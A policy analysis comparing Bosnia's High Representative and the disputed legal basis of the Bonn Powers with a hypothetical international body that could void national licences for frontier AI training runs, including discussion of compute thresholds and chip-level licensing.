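# Bosnia's High Representative as a model for an international body that overrules governments on AI training

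## What is the High Representative, and what would it mean to overrule a government on AI training?

The High Representative for Bosnia and Herzegovina is a foreign official who oversees the civilian side of the peace agreement that ended the Bosnian war in 1995. The official heads the Office of the High Representative (OHR) in Sarajevo. Since December 1997, holders of the post have claimed the power to impose laws on the country and dismiss its elected politicians. They have made almost 1,000 decisions using this power, according to *Bonn Voyage* (Pepić, 2025), a policy brief critical of the office. A group of outside governments chooses the High Representative, and Bosnian voters have no say.

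A similar power comes up in discussions of advanced AI. If a government allows a company to train a very capable AI model, and other countries believe the training endangers them too, could an international body cancel the permission? Bosnia has almost thirty years of experience with an outside authority that replaces domestic decisions in roughly this way.

### Bosnia after the war

Bosnia and Herzegovina was one of the six republics of Yugoslavia, a socialist federation that broke up in the early 1990s. About 43 per cent of its people were Bosnian Muslims (now called Bosniaks), 33 per cent Serbs and 17 per cent Croats, according to *The Conflicts*, an outline history by the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), the UN court that tried the war's crimes. In March 1992 more than 60 per cent of Bosnian citizens voted for independence in a referendum that the Bosnian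 Serbs boycotted. The Bosnian Serbs rebelled the next month with the support of Serbia and the Yugoslav army, and quickly took more than 60 per cent of the country. Bosnian Croats then declared their own republic with Croatia's support. The war drove two million people, more than half the population, from their homes. At Srebrenica in July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 8,000 Muslim men and boys in an act of genocide. After collecting data on the war's victims for twelve years, the tribunal's demographers put the number of dead at 104,732 in their final estimate (ICTY 2011).

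Negotiators reached a peace agreement at Dayton, Ohio, in November 1995, and the parties signed it in Paris on 14 December. Bosnia's constitution is an annex to the agreement. OHR's *Constitution of Bosnia and Herzegovina* keeps the country as a single state but divides it into two largely self-governing Entities: the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina, where mainly Bosniaks and Croats live, and Republika Srpska, which has a Serb majority. It gives the central state ten responsibilities, including foreign policy, customs, immigration and air traffic control. Powers not expressly assigned to the state belong to the Entities.

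Even on the few matters assigned to it, the state can act only when several groups agree. A law needs a majority in both chambers of parliament, and it fails if two-thirds of the members from either Entity vote against it. Republika Srpska has 14 of the 42 seats in one chamber and 5 of the 15 in the other, so ten of its members in the first or four in the second can block any bill. The Bosniak, Croat or Serb delegates can also declare that a bill threatens a vital interest of their people, which then requires the bill to win a majority within each of the three groups. The presidency has three members, one from each people. These rules make sense as a way to end a war in which each side feared domination by the others. They also make it easy for parliament to deadlock, and High Representatives came to enact laws when it did.

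The High Representative did not start out with the power to overrule Bosnia's authorities. Annex 10 of the Dayton agreement, reproduced in the Office of the High Representative's (OHR) *Agreement on Civilian Implementation*, creates the post and gives it modest-sounding tasks, such as monitoring the settlement and coordinating civilian agencies. The larger powers date from a December 1997 conference in Bonn where, by OHR's account, the Peace Implementation Council asked the High Representative to remove officials who violated their legal commitments and to impose laws when Bosnia's legislatures failed to pass them. Lawyers still argue over whether the conference could grant these "Bonn Powers".

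The Peace Implementation Council (PIC) is an informal group of 55 states and organisations that formed in London in December 1995 to support the peace agreement. Its executive group, the Steering Board, chooses the High Representative and gives the office political guidance. OHR's *The Peace Implementation Council and its Steering Board* lists the board's members as Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, two European Union bodies, and Turkey on behalf of the Organisation of the Islamic Conference. Russia announced in July 2021 that it would stop taking part in the board's meetings.

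The OHR is tiny for an institution that can overrule parliaments. It has 21 international staff, 17 of them on loan from governments, about 80 Bosnian staff, and a budget of just under €5.9 million for 2025/2026, according to OHR's *General Information*. It has also lacked a permanent head since the middle of 2026. Christian Schmidt announced his resignation in May after almost five years as High Representative, and the Steering Board met in early June without agreeing on a successor, as Xinhua's *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative* (2026) reported. At the end of June the board named his deputy, Louis Crishock, as Acting High Representative. The board aimed to make a permanent appointment by 14 July, according to OHR's *Statement of the Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council* (2026). Crishock was still Acting High Representative on 2 December, when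 Sarajevo Times' *Crishock after the PIC Session* (2026) covered the board's latest meeting.

### Training runs, chips and licences

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Developers start with random values, have the model make predictions about a batch of text or other data, measure how wrong the predictions are, and shift each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. A training run is this whole process, from start to finish. A frontier training run is one at or near the limit of current capability, and it can last for months.

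Training an AI model consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding, so the natural measure of a training run's size is the number of operations it uses. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers that may have a fractional part. The total for a run is its training compute. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s means operations per second and describes how fast a chip or a data centre works.

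A rough calculation shows why large runs need so many chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10²⁶ FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros, as the level that has become standard for extra scrutiny. A leading AI chip of recent years can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a single chip would need 10¹¹ seconds, or more than 3,000 years, to complete such a run. Ten thousand chips sharing the work perfectly would need nearly four months. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Because the chips must exchange results constantly, developers usually pack them into large data centres with very fast connections. This concentration is a large part of why outside control is conceivable. The same paper noted that only a few companies could then carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice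 a year.

Training compute measures the size of a run, though, and only indirectly what the finished model can do. The paper would let its threshold rise over time so that it keeps affecting only a small number of systems. But better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers get more capability from the same number of operations. A later run below the threshold may produce a more capable model than an earlier run above it, so anyone who writes a FLOP figure into a rule should expect to revise it.

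*National licence* here means a government's permission for a given training run, whether or not its law provides for a formal permit. A government that has no licensing law but knowingly lets a run go ahead has also given permission.

Proposals for international agreements often combine licensing with a ban. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them. It distinguishes strict thresholds, above which a proposal would prohibit training, from regulated thresholds, above which training would need a licence or monitoring. Four of the eight give figures for the ban, which range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold spread. Where a proposal has both thresholds, a licence matters only for training runs between them.

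*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) bases its requirements for getting a licence on the US agencies that approve aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants. Before development begins, a developer would have to present a safety case, meaning a reasoned argument with evidence that the model will be safe enough. The developer would also need safeguards such as keeping the computers off outside networks. A licence of this type might permit one developer to carry out one training run, up to a stated size and under stated security conditions. The developer would not be allowed to start without approval, grow the run past the stated size, or drop the safeguards halfway through. Whether the developer may later sell the model could be a separate decision.

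### What counts as an override

An override is a decision by an international body that takes legal effect in place of a national one, without the national authority's consent. International bodies also take milder actions that can look similar. If a government has licensed a large training run and an international AI body objects, the test is whether the licence is still valid after the body acts.

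If the international body can only advise, the government still makes the final decision. The body may call a training run reckless in a published report, and the government may ignore it. The United Nations' recent AI initiatives are advisory in this way. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, describes the launch in September 2025 of a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a group of experts called the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Neither can change a national decision.

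A body that can inspect and report can do more. Its inspectors might visit the data centre, count the chips, compare the developer's records with its declarations and tell other states what they found. Their findings can badly embarrass a government and give other states grounds to respond, but the licence remains valid.

Exclusion from trade hurts more. Other states might refuse to sell chips to the country or close their markets to its AI products, perhaps on the body's recommendation. The training run may become so expensive that the government gives it up, but that would still be the government's own decision, made under pressure. A country with enough chips already inside its borders might carry on.

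An override voids the licence, so a company that continues to train is breaking the law even if its own government wants the training to continue. The High Representative's decisions also take direct legal effect. A law imposed this way is binding in Bosnia although no Bosnian parliament passed it.

In the definition, "consent" means consent to the particular decision. A state may have agreed earlier, in a treaty, that an international body could overrule it, and both Entities signed the annex that created the High Representative. If such prior agreement disqualified a power, hardly anything would count as an override, since most international bodies rest on a treaty.

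The Bonn Powers also let the High Representative impose a law when parliament has failed to pass one. An international body overseeing AI would face the same situation in any country without a licensing law. With no permit to revoke, it would have to impose a prohibition or an entire licensing system to stop a training run, which is much more intrusive than revoking a single permit.

Some technical proposals would have a similar effect without relying on law. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes *offline licensing*, which would give each chip a finite budget of operations. A chip that had used up its budget would stop until an outside authority renewed it, so the authority could halt a run by withholding renewal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) considers chips that would perform certain training runs only with a cryptographic signature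 for that specific run. In one version, all or a majority of a set of governments would have to sign. A government could then license a run on its own soil, but the chips would not perform it without enough signatures from the other governments.

A lock of this sort would leave its licence formally untouched, so it is not an override in the sense used here, though the practical difference might be slight. But manufacturers would have to build the lock into future chips, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* says would probably take regulation or a treaty. That would again raise a legal question, this time about who may order the lock and who holds the key.

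### Why compare the two

International organisations have held greater power over a territory than the High Representative has, usually by becoming its government. Sicilianos (2019), in *L'administration territoriale par les Nations Unies*, a report for the Institute of International Law, distinguishes such cases from Bosnia's. In Kosovo and East Timor, the Security Council set up international administrations that exercised governmental powers in place of a state. In Bosnia, the state authorities exercise their usual powers, such as legislating and running ministries, while the High Representative supervises them and occasionally replaces one of their decisions. This arrangement has lasted for decades, which is rare. An international AI body would be in the same position, since it would have no reason to govern the country where a data centre stands and would need to change only one kind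 of decision in a state that otherwise governs itself.

People who design AI institutions have mostly used other precedents. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* reviews 49 proposals for new bodies and groups them under seven institutional models. No published proposal appears to be modeled on the OHR, so this report draws its own comparison.

The comparison is lopsided in at least one respect. Bosnia in 1995 was a small country coming out of a ruinous war, while the states whose decisions on frontier training matter most include the United States and China. Both have been among the outside powers in Bosnia, but they would be the governments to overrule on AI training. The United States sits on the Steering Board that guides the High Representative, and China belonged to the PIC until it resigned in May 2000.

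## Where does the power to impose decisions come from, and is it lawful?

No treaty gives the High Representative an explicit power to impose laws or dismiss politicians. Holders of the post have relied instead on a clause that lets them interpret their own mandate. In December 1997 the Peace Implementation Council (PIC) encouraged a broad reading of that clause, and the United Nations Security Council backed that reading six months later. Lawyers who argue over the Bonn Powers mostly disagree about a few sentences in these documents.

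### What the parties signed in 1995

Annex 10 has only six articles. Five parties signed it: the Republic of Bosnia and Herzegovina, its two Entities, Croatia, and the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, which then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro. In OHR's *Annex 10*, they request a High Representative to "facilitate the Parties' own efforts" and to coordinate the foreign organisations working in the country.

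Article II requires the High Representative to monitor the settlement, keep in close contact with the parties to promote compliance, and coordinate the civilian agencies while respecting their autonomy. The official also attends donors' meetings, reports to the UN and interested governments, and guides the head of the international police mission. The most open-ended task is to "facilitate, as the High Representative judges necessary, the resolution of any difficulties" in civilian implementation. The article contains nothing about laws, decrees, dismissals or penalties, and it expressly denies the official any authority over the foreign troops in Bosnia.

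Most of the later argument is based on two short articles of Annex 10. Article IV obliges the parties to "fully cooperate" with the High Representative. Article V makes the official "the final authority in theater regarding interpretation of this Agreement" on civilian implementation. "In theater" is a military term for the area of operations, here Bosnia, and "this Agreement" means Annex 10. Other parts of the Dayton agreement have their own arrangements for interpretation. On its face, then, Article V lets the High Representative settle disputes about the High Representative's job, but not about the constitution, which is a different annex.

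The day after the parties signed in Paris, the Security Council endorsed the new post in *UN Resolution S/RES/1031 (1995)* (1995), known as Resolution 1031. It also agreed to the appointment of Carl Bildt and confirmed his final authority to interpret Annex 10. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to take measures that bind states once it has found a threat to international peace. It went much further for the multinational military force, authorising states to "take all necessary measures" to secure compliance with the military annex. It gave Bildt no comparable authority, so at the end of 1995 he could interpret his mandate but had no stated means of compelling anyone.

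### From recommendations to binding decisions

By the spring of 1997 the governments behind the peace agreement were losing patience. When the foreign ministers of the Steering Board met at Sintra, Portugal, on 30 May, they agreed unanimously that all of Bosnia's authorities were failing to meet their obligations in full, according to the Peace Implementation Council's *PIC Sintra Declaration* (1997). They still expected the High Representative to work mainly through recommendations. For example, they wanted Bosnia to have laws on citizenship and passports in place by 1 August. If Bosnia missed the deadline, the High Representative was to recommend action to the Steering Board.

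The ministers went further on the media, declaring that the High Representative had the right to "curtail or suspend" any network or programme whose output persistently and blatantly contravened the letter or spirit of the peace agreement. Annex 10 does not mention the media, and the ministers cited no article of it for this right.

Two weeks later, in *Resolution 1112 (1997)*, the UN Security Council welcomed the Sintra conclusions and agreed to Carlos Westendorp as Bildt's successor. The Council also stated that in a dispute the High Representative could give his interpretation, make recommendations to the Bosnian authorities, and publish them, but it did not mention binding decisions.

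Westendorp took a broader view of the job. "If you read Dayton very carefully," he said, Annex 10 gave him "the possibility to interpret my own authorities and powers". *Bosnia Reclaiming Local Power from International Authority*, which quotes him, explains the reasoning. The local authorities owed the High Representative full cooperation. If they withheld it, he could conclude that binding decisions were appropriate, because he had the final say on what the agreement meant.

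The full Peace Implementation Council (PIC) met in Bonn on 9 and 10 December 1997. Bosnia's parliament had still not passed the citizenship and passport laws. The *PIC Bonn Conclusions* demanded them by 15 December, and this time the High Representative was to take "appropriate measures" himself if parliament missed the deadline. The same deadline and threat applied to a law on the Council of Ministers, Bosnia's state government.

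The general statement of the power is in section XI.2, at the end of the main document, where the PIC "welcomes the High Representative's intention" to use his final authority over interpretation "to facilitate the resolution of difficulties by making binding decisions, as he judges necessary". Most of this wording comes from Annex 10, which gives him "final authority" in Article V and the task of facilitating the resolution of difficulties in Article II. The phrase "by making binding decisions" is new, and it considerably changes the meaning of "facilitate".

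Section XI.2 covers three matters. The High Representative may decide when and where the common institutions meet and who chairs them. He may take interim measures when the parties cannot agree. He may also take "other measures" to ensure that the peace agreement takes effect throughout Bosnia and that the common institutions run smoothly. These can include "actions against persons holding public office" who miss meetings without good cause, or whom the High Representative finds in breach of their legal commitments.

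In this section, the PIC welcomed something that Westendorp intended to do, but it did not grant, delegate or authorise anything. The section does not contain the words "law", "dismiss" or "remove", so OHR's later account, in which the PIC asked the High Representative to impose laws and remove officials, goes further than the text. But the delegates had just threatened "appropriate measures" over three unpassed laws, and it is hard to believe that they had only the scheduling of meetings in mind.

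Interim measures would stay in force until the Presidency or the Council of Ministers had adopted its own decision on the issue, consistent with the peace agreement. The conclusions do not specify who judges consistency. If the High Representative does, he can keep his own measure in force by rejecting any replacement. Both bodies are executive, which suggests that the drafters had government decisions in mind more than statutes. The "other measures" have no expiry, and the phrase excludes very little, so a High Representative who wanted a law to last would naturally rely on it.

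Westendorp's report to the UN for the last three months of 1997, published as OHR's *8th Report of the High Representative*, already departs somewhat from the Bonn wording. He wrote that the conference had welcomed his intention to make binding decisions on "certain specific issues", but in the same passage he described his authority as covering interpretation of "the Peace Agreement". At Bonn, as in Article V, it covered only interpretation of the agreement on civilian implementation.

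### Can an official interpret his way to a new power?

Westendorp's theory has a basis in the treaty. Somebody has to decide what "facilitate" covers, and the parties gave that decision to the High Representative. On this view the PIC didn't need to grant him any power, which would explain why it only welcomed his intention.

An official with the last word on his own mandate could give himself any power he liked. Tim Banning (2015), in *The ‘Bonn Powers’ of the High Representative in Bosnia Herzegovina*, examined whether the law allows this. His standards included the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires interpreters to give a treaty's words their ordinary meaning, in good faith, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. He also applied the doctrine of implied powers, which allows an international organisation some unwritten powers if it needs them to perform its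 functions. He concluded that the Bonn Powers "do not qualify as a legal power" and are "a powerful, but delusive legal fiction".

Republika Srpska's side has relied heavily on Banning. *The Illegality of the Bonn Powers*, a BiH Dayton Project paper written while Valentin Inzko was High Representative, sets out that side's legal case at length. The paper argues for one party and selects its evidence accordingly. It quotes Banning's view that a right to interpret is not a carte blanche, because international organisations may not generate their own powers. It also quotes his argument that imposing substantial legislation and removing elected officials goes so far beyond interpretation that it amounts to revising Annex 10.

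The paper also argues from context. Bosnia's constitution, which is part of the same peace settlement, sets out who makes the country's laws. It mentions the High Representative only once, as the chair of a temporary commission in an annex on transitional arrangements. On this argument, the parties would hardly have designed an elaborate system of vetoes while also letting a foreign official legislate around it. Matthew Parish, a former OHR lawyer whom the paper quotes, finds it "quite far-fetched" that the presidents who signed Annex 10 meant to give an unelected outsider such powers.

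On the text of Annex 10 alone, the critics have the stronger argument. The power to interpret "coordinate" can settle whether a certain agency falls within the High Representative's remit, but reading "facilitate the resolution of difficulties" to include enacting a permanent law takes the decision away from the people whose efforts the official was supposed to facilitate. The objection is weaker for smaller interventions. If the three members of the Presidency cannot agree on where to meet, setting a place and time arguably facilitates their work. The Bonn list runs from decisions of this kind to action against elected officials, so the legal answer may differ from one power to another.

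Westendorp later conceded that the method was "not very legal", and Charles Crawford, a former British ambassador who helped to devise the powers, wrote that they had "no real legal basis at all". The BiH Dayton Project paper quotes both remarks and has an interest in emphasizing them, but it cites a published book for Westendorp's and Crawford's own website for his. The remarks are damaging evidence of what the designers believed, but they do not settle the legal question, since a power can be lawful for reasons its inventors overlooked, or acquire a better basis later.

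Republika Srpska also challenges the authority of the PIC itself. The paper argues that no body can delegate a power it lacks, and that the PIC has no legal powers. The PIC came into being at its own first meeting, and the peace agreement does not mention it or place the High Representative under its command.

The documents support the paper's two points, that the PIC could not confer new powers and that it never purported to. Annex 10 does not mention the PIC, and the Bonn delegates themselves described the Steering Board's role as "political guidance". The argument refutes the claim that the Bonn conference created the powers. It is weaker against Westendorp's theory that the power came from Article V and the PIC only welcomed it. Without the PIC as a source of the powers, the High Representative's defenders need either the interpretive argument or the Security Council.

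### The Security Council's endorsement

Annex 10 gave the Security Council a part in the High Representative's mandate from the start. The parties asked the official to carry out the listed tasks "as entrusted by a U.N. Security Council resolution". The Republika Srpska paper is therefore wrong to state that the parties created the post and its functions "with no involvement of the Security Council". But the same sentence of the annex also helps the paper's side, because the Security Council was to entrust "the tasks set out below", and those tasks do not include making laws.

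The UN Security Council (1997) at first responded only briefly to the Bonn conclusions. Resolution 1144, adopted on 19 December 1997, mainly extended the UN police mission in Bosnia. One paragraph expresses support for the conclusions as a whole and singles out their recommendations about the police. The resolution does not mention binding decisions or invoke Chapter VII.

The UN Security Council's *Security Council resolution 1174 (1998) on the situation in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (1998), adopted on 15 June 1998, gives much better support for the High Representative's power. This time the Security Council acted under Chapter VII. It repeated its wording from the previous summer, that in a dispute the High Representative may give his interpretation and make recommendations, and added that he may "make binding decisions as he judges necessary on issues as elaborated" by the PIC in Bonn. The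 addition is good evidence that the Security Council meant to support more than recommendations.

Opponents focus on the Security Council's wording, which "reaffirms" that the High Representative may make binding decisions but does not decide that he may. Banning, in a passage that the Republika Srpska paper quotes, argues that this merely repeats the PIC's conclusions and expresses political support. He adds that the Security Council can delegate powers only to its own subsidiary organs, and that the OHR has never been one. The contrast with Kosovo and East Timor supports his case, since the Security Council expressly gave its missions there governmental authority.

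This is a serious argument, but it does not rule out the resolution as support for the powers. "Reaffirms" is an odd verb, since in Resolution 1112 the Security Council had affirmed only interpretations and recommendations. If the paragraph simply restated the existing position, the words about binding decisions would be unnecessary. A reader can reasonably take it as the Security Council's own view, under Chapter VII, of what Article V allows. Opponents can just as reasonably reply that such a large power needs a clearer grant. The BiH Dayton Project never quotes this paragraph of Resolution 1174 in its sixteen-page paper on the illegality of the powers, though it is the most awkward text for its side.

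In its 2007 *Berić* decision, the European Court of Human Rights accepted the argument that the Security Council had lawfully delegated the High Representative's powers under Chapter VII. The paper replies that "to endorse is not to delegate", a fair point about Resolution 1031. It also claims that the Security Council had no control over the High Representative because the resolution did not even request him to report to the Council. The resolution makes no such request of him directly, but paragraph 32 asks the UN Secretary-General to submit the High Representative's reports to the Council.

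The paper makes a stronger case that the OHR has changed its account of where its powers come from. In *Berić*, the office traced them to international instruments, including Security Council decisions, and argued that no individual state was responsible for its acts. In a later case before a United States federal court, by the paper's account, it presented itself as an organ of the states that make up the PIC. An institution with a clear founding text would have had less room to change its position.

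Even on the most favourable reading, Resolution 1174 has limits. It covers "issues as elaborated" in Bonn, so a permanent law has to fit under the vague heading of "other measures". It also leaves primary responsibility for the peace process with Bosnia's own authorities. The Security Council passed it six months after the Bonn conference, and decisions made in between had only the weaker support of Resolution 1144. In Resolution 1256, the UN Security Council (1999) paid tribute to Westendorp's work and reaffirmed his office's authority to interpret Annex 10, but the paragraph on that authority does not mention binding decisions.

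Britain told the Security Council in October 2025 that the Council had endorsed the Bonn Powers in "several" Chapter VII resolutions (UK FCDO, 2025). New endorsements have become difficult to obtain. RFE/RL's *UN Security Council Extends Bosnian Peacekeeping Force After Russia, China Appeased* reported that in November 2021 the members removed every mention of the OHR from a resolution on the European Union's peacekeeping force to win Russian and Chinese votes. Such an omission does not repeal earlier resolutions, but it means the legal case rests increasingly on what the Council was willing to write in the late 1990s, when neither Russia nor China vetoed Resolution 1174.

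### Do years of compliance amount to consent?

Another defence is that Bosnian institutions treated the High Representatives' decisions as law for long periods. Under the Vienna Convention, later practice can influence what a treaty means if it shows that the parties agree on its interpretation. There was also a little local participation at Bonn, where, according to the conclusions, Bosnia's Presidency endorsed the draft citizenship and passport laws. However, it agreed to the drafts, not to Westendorp's power to impose them.

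Agreement is hard to show. People comply with orders for many reasons, including fear of losing their jobs, and a party that obeys under protest has not accepted the other side's reading. According to the BiH Dayton Project paper, Paddy Ashdown, High Representative from 2002 to 2006, recognised that his decrees depended on Bosnians accepting them. That describes how the power worked in practice, but it would be a strange basis for a legal duty, since the duty would end whenever people stopped accepting it.

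Republika Srpska signed Annex 10 but now rejects the High Representative's power to impose decisions. In a report to the Security Council, Republika Srpska (2023) called on the High Representative to disavow the "illegal 'Bonn Powers'" and close the office. It separately disputes the appointment of Christian Schmidt, whose authority Russia and China also refused to recognise (Security Council Report, 2025). But its objection to the Bonn Powers is older and would apply to any holder of the post.

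Supporters and opponents of the High Representative both appeal to the Dayton peace agreement. On 5 June 2026 the British embassy in Sarajevo backed a High Representative with full powers, "as established by the Dayton peace agreement", in a statement carried by Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ambasada Velike Britanije*. The next day the Bosnian Serb politician Željka Cvijanović welcomed a message from the United States embassy about reconsidering the international presence in Bosnia, and called for the office to close and for a return to the Dayton framework, according to Oslobođenje's *Cvijanović podržala SAD i zatražila ukidanje "tzv. bonskih ovlasti" u BiH* (2026). In a 2024 debate, the American representative had still supported the High Representative's use of the Bonn Powers, according to the United Nations record.

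Taken together, the texts give the High Representative a defensible claim to make some binding decisions, most clearly interim measures taken after June 1998 on the matters discussed in Bonn. The claim is doubtful for other decisions, especially permanent laws and anything that depends on Article V alone. A court could still uphold the wider powers by reading Resolution 1174 broadly, but it would be basing a great deal of legislation on one verb in one paragraph.

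### Writing the power into a treaty

States drafting a treaty on AI training could state explicitly that the international AI body may void a national licence for a training run above a stated size, on stated grounds, with immediate effect. Every government would then know what it was giving up, and some would refuse to sign. Those with the most advanced AI companies would be the most likely to refuse, and without them the treaty would not cover the training runs that matter most.

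Or the drafters could follow Annex 10 by asking the body to "facilitate the resolution of difficulties" over frontier training and making its director the final interpreter of the treaty. More states would probably join. Some years later, after a frightening incident, a conference of governments could welcome the director's intention to void licences. This approach has a real advantage because it can produce a power that nobody could have negotiated openly. The Dayton talks might well have failed if the mediators had asked the warring parties to let a foreigner legislate for them.

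The drawback is that every government subject to a decision would have a credible legal argument for ignoring it. The High Representative has operated despite such an argument for almost thirty years, but an AI body may not have even one year to resolve it. A frontier training run can finish in months, so a government could dispute the body's powers and have its model before anyone settled the question.

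An AI body may also find it harder to gain new powers through a vague treaty. States know about the Bonn conclusions, and a wary one would probably insist that the director's authority to interpret the treaty does not include creating new powers. The body would still need some flexibility, since any threshold in FLOP goes out of date. The treaty could let it adjust the threshold by a set procedure, but require the member states' fresh consent before it gained any new kind of power over a licence. If Annex 10 had contained a similar rule, Westendorp would have needed new signatures from the parties before he imposed a law, and they could not agree on a passport.

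## What has the High Representative imposed, whom has he removed, and with what result?

Westendorp first used his new power within a week of the Bonn conference, when he imposed a law on citizenship. Fifteen months later he dismissed the president of Republika Srpska. Both decisions are short public documents, and they show how an override works more clearly than the conference's cautious wording does.

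### The citizenship law of December 1997

On 16 December, the day after the deadline set at Bonn, Westendorp wrote to the three members of the Presidency. By his account in OHR's *Decision imposing the Law on Citizenship of BiH* (1997), parliament had passed two of the three laws the conference had demanded, those on travel documents and the Council of Ministers. The upper house had voted on both only that day, but he treated them as properly adopted. Neither house had passed the citizenship law.

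Westendorp's finding that the domestic bodies had failed to act contained only that fact. He expressed regret, but he did not discuss why members had objected or whether another week would have helped. He then cited his authority under Annex 10 and Article XI of the Bonn conclusions without argument, and did not say which article of Annex 10 he meant or how it allowed him to legislate.

Westendorp decided that the citizenship law would enter into force by 1 January 1998, about two weeks later, and told the Presidency to have it published in the *Official Gazette*, the journal that prints Bosnia's laws. It appeared in issue 4/97, according to OHR's *HR Decision on the Law on Citizenship of Bosnia and Herzegovina* (1997). A judge or registrar who looked up the law would therefore find Westendorp's text in the same place as any law that parliament had passed, and could apply it without taking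 a view on the Bonn Powers.

Westendorp called the law interim and said it would apply until parliament adopted it "in due form, without amendments and no conditions attached". The Bonn conclusions had provided for the Presidency or the Council of Ministers to replace interim measures with their own decisions. Westendorp gave the task to parliament, which makes sense for a law, but members could only approve his wording, and it stayed in force even if they refused. Parliament eventually adopted the law, and the gazette published it again in 1999.

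Under Westendorp's law, every citizen of either Entity is a citizen of Bosnia, and anyone who loses the citizenship of one Entity without gaining that of the other loses Bosnian citizenship too. Bosnians may hold a second nationality only under an agreement with the other country that parliament has approved. Without one, a Bosnian who voluntarily becomes a citizen of another country loses Bosnian citizenship. Many Bosnian Croats and Serbs had close ties to Croatia and Yugoslavia, so this rule directly affected the loyalties over which the war had been fought.

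The law still left much to the Entities, whose authorities decide most individual applications. The state ministry has two months to send a doubtful decision back, and if the two sides still disagree, the case goes to Bosnia's Constitutional Court. Westendorp imposed the draft he had already submitted to parliament, though he could have written a law that centralised the country much more.

In the letter, Westendorp also summoned the responsible ministers to his office three days later to discuss next steps. He told the Presidency that he was sending the letter to the media and that translations would follow the next morning.

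### Removing a president

Nikola Poplašen belonged to the Serb Radical Party, a nationalist party that wanted Republika Srpska to join Yugoslavia. In September 1998 he won the Entity's presidency by 36,078 votes, as International Crisis Group's *Republika Srpska* (1999) recounts. He defeated Biljana Plavšić, whom foreign organisations had supported so obviously that it probably cost her votes. Poplašen wanted to get rid of her prime minister, Milorad Dodik. But the coalition behind Dodik held 45 of the assembly's 83 seats, and he stayed on as caretaker while the new president looked for somebody else. (Dodik was then the foreigners' favoured partner. He later became the High Representative's most prominent opponent.)

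Republika Srpska's constitution gave a new president ten days to nominate a prime minister. Poplašen took fifty, and his nominee, Dragan Kalinić, could not win a majority. A second candidate failed in January, after two people on his list of ministers said nobody had asked them to serve. Poplašen then tried the assembly's speaker, hoping to split the coalition. On 3 March 1999 he moved to dismiss Dodik, at the request of 26 assembly members.

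The constitution allowed a president to dismiss a prime minister in a crisis if at least twenty members initiated it. Westendorp wrote to Poplašen the next day that this rule did not cover a caretaker prime minister, and asked him to confirm that he had withdrawn the motion. Poplašen replied by questioning Westendorp's reading of the constitution. On 5 March Westendorp removed him.

This time Westendorp set out his legal grounds at some length. In OHR's *Decision removing Mr. Nikola Poplasen from the Office of President* (1999), he first cited Article V of Annex 10 and his task of helping to resolve difficulties in civilian implementation. Annex 10 defines civilian implementation to include setting up political and constitutional institutions, so a president who prevents a government from forming is arguably causing such a difficulty. Westendorp then cited the passage in the Bonn conclusions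 on action against office-holders, a PIC declaration from Madrid in December 1998, and an article in the rules of Bosnia's election commission. He did not cite Resolution 1174, although the Security Council had adopted it nine months earlier and it supported him better than anything he did cite.

Westendorp's reasons for removing Poplašen vary a lot in strength. The strongest is that Poplašen had refused for months to nominate the one candidate who could command a majority, which left Republika Srpska without a confirmed government for almost half a year. Westendorp also accused him of refusing to sign laws that the assembly had duly passed. Both are serious charges against any president in a parliamentary system. The charge about Dodik's dismissal is weaker because it depended on a disputed reading of Republika Srpska's own constitution, and Annex 10 did not make the High Representative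 the final interpreter of that document. Westendorp also accused Poplašen of publicly challenging a decision by the High Representative about civilian command of the armed forces. It is uncomfortable to see an official list disagreement with him as a reason for dismissing someone, and Westendorp both brought and decided every charge.

The order took effect immediately and forbade Poplašen to exercise any presidential rights or powers. Westendorp expected the vice-president to succeed him. If that failed, a replacement would take over "in accordance with generally accepted practice", a phrase that left unclear who would then be president.

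The order failed at this point. Republika Srpska's assembly objected to the removal, and OHR replied in a press release on 8 March that the removal was "final and irrevocable". Poplašen still insisted that he was president. His vice-president, Mirko Šarović, invited a new candidate to form a government, using powers he said Poplašen had delegated to him. OHR insisted that Šarović could not act as president unless he took over the job completely, which he would do only with the assembly's support. On 25 March Westendorp wrote to Šarović that he would stop pressing him. The presidency stayed vacant, and a vice-president had no power to nominate a prime minister.

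Removing Poplašen stopped him from dismissing Dodik, but it did not produce a confirmed government, the lack of which had been Westendorp's main complaint. Dodik stayed on as caretaker, which was acceptable to OHR. The political backlash is hard to measure because other events soon followed. A few hours after the removal, an international arbitrator took the town of Brčko out of Republika Srpska's exclusive control, and on the night of 24 March NATO began bombing Yugoslavia. The International Crisis Group thought the quarrel over Brčko had made the removal "almost cost-free at the political level", since the assembly spent most of its time on the town. The group also reported two bombs at OHR's office in Banja Luka, but nobody could say how far anger about Poplašen was behind them.

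Westendorp knew about the Brčko decision when he acted. According to the group, he seems to have thought that failing to carry out his threat to Poplašen would do more harm than good. An official with few other means of enforcement has to worry about empty threats, because each one makes the next less believable.

### From ninety decisions a year to a handful

High Representatives soon used the power routinely. Peace Accords Matrix's *Verification/Monitoring Mechanism*, part of a research database on peace agreements, counts ninety decisions in 1999. These removed and suspended elected officials and dealt with property laws, the return of refugees, state symbols and constitutional questions. High Representatives have made almost 1,000 decisions since 1997, or about 35 a year, so the 1999 figure was more than twice the average.

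Wolfgang Petritsch and Paddy Ashdown, who held the post in succession from 1999 to early 2006, made most of the decisions. Between them they imposed laws that created a state border service and a state court, and removed well over a hundred people from office. The terms of office in the table below follow OHR's list of High Representatives.

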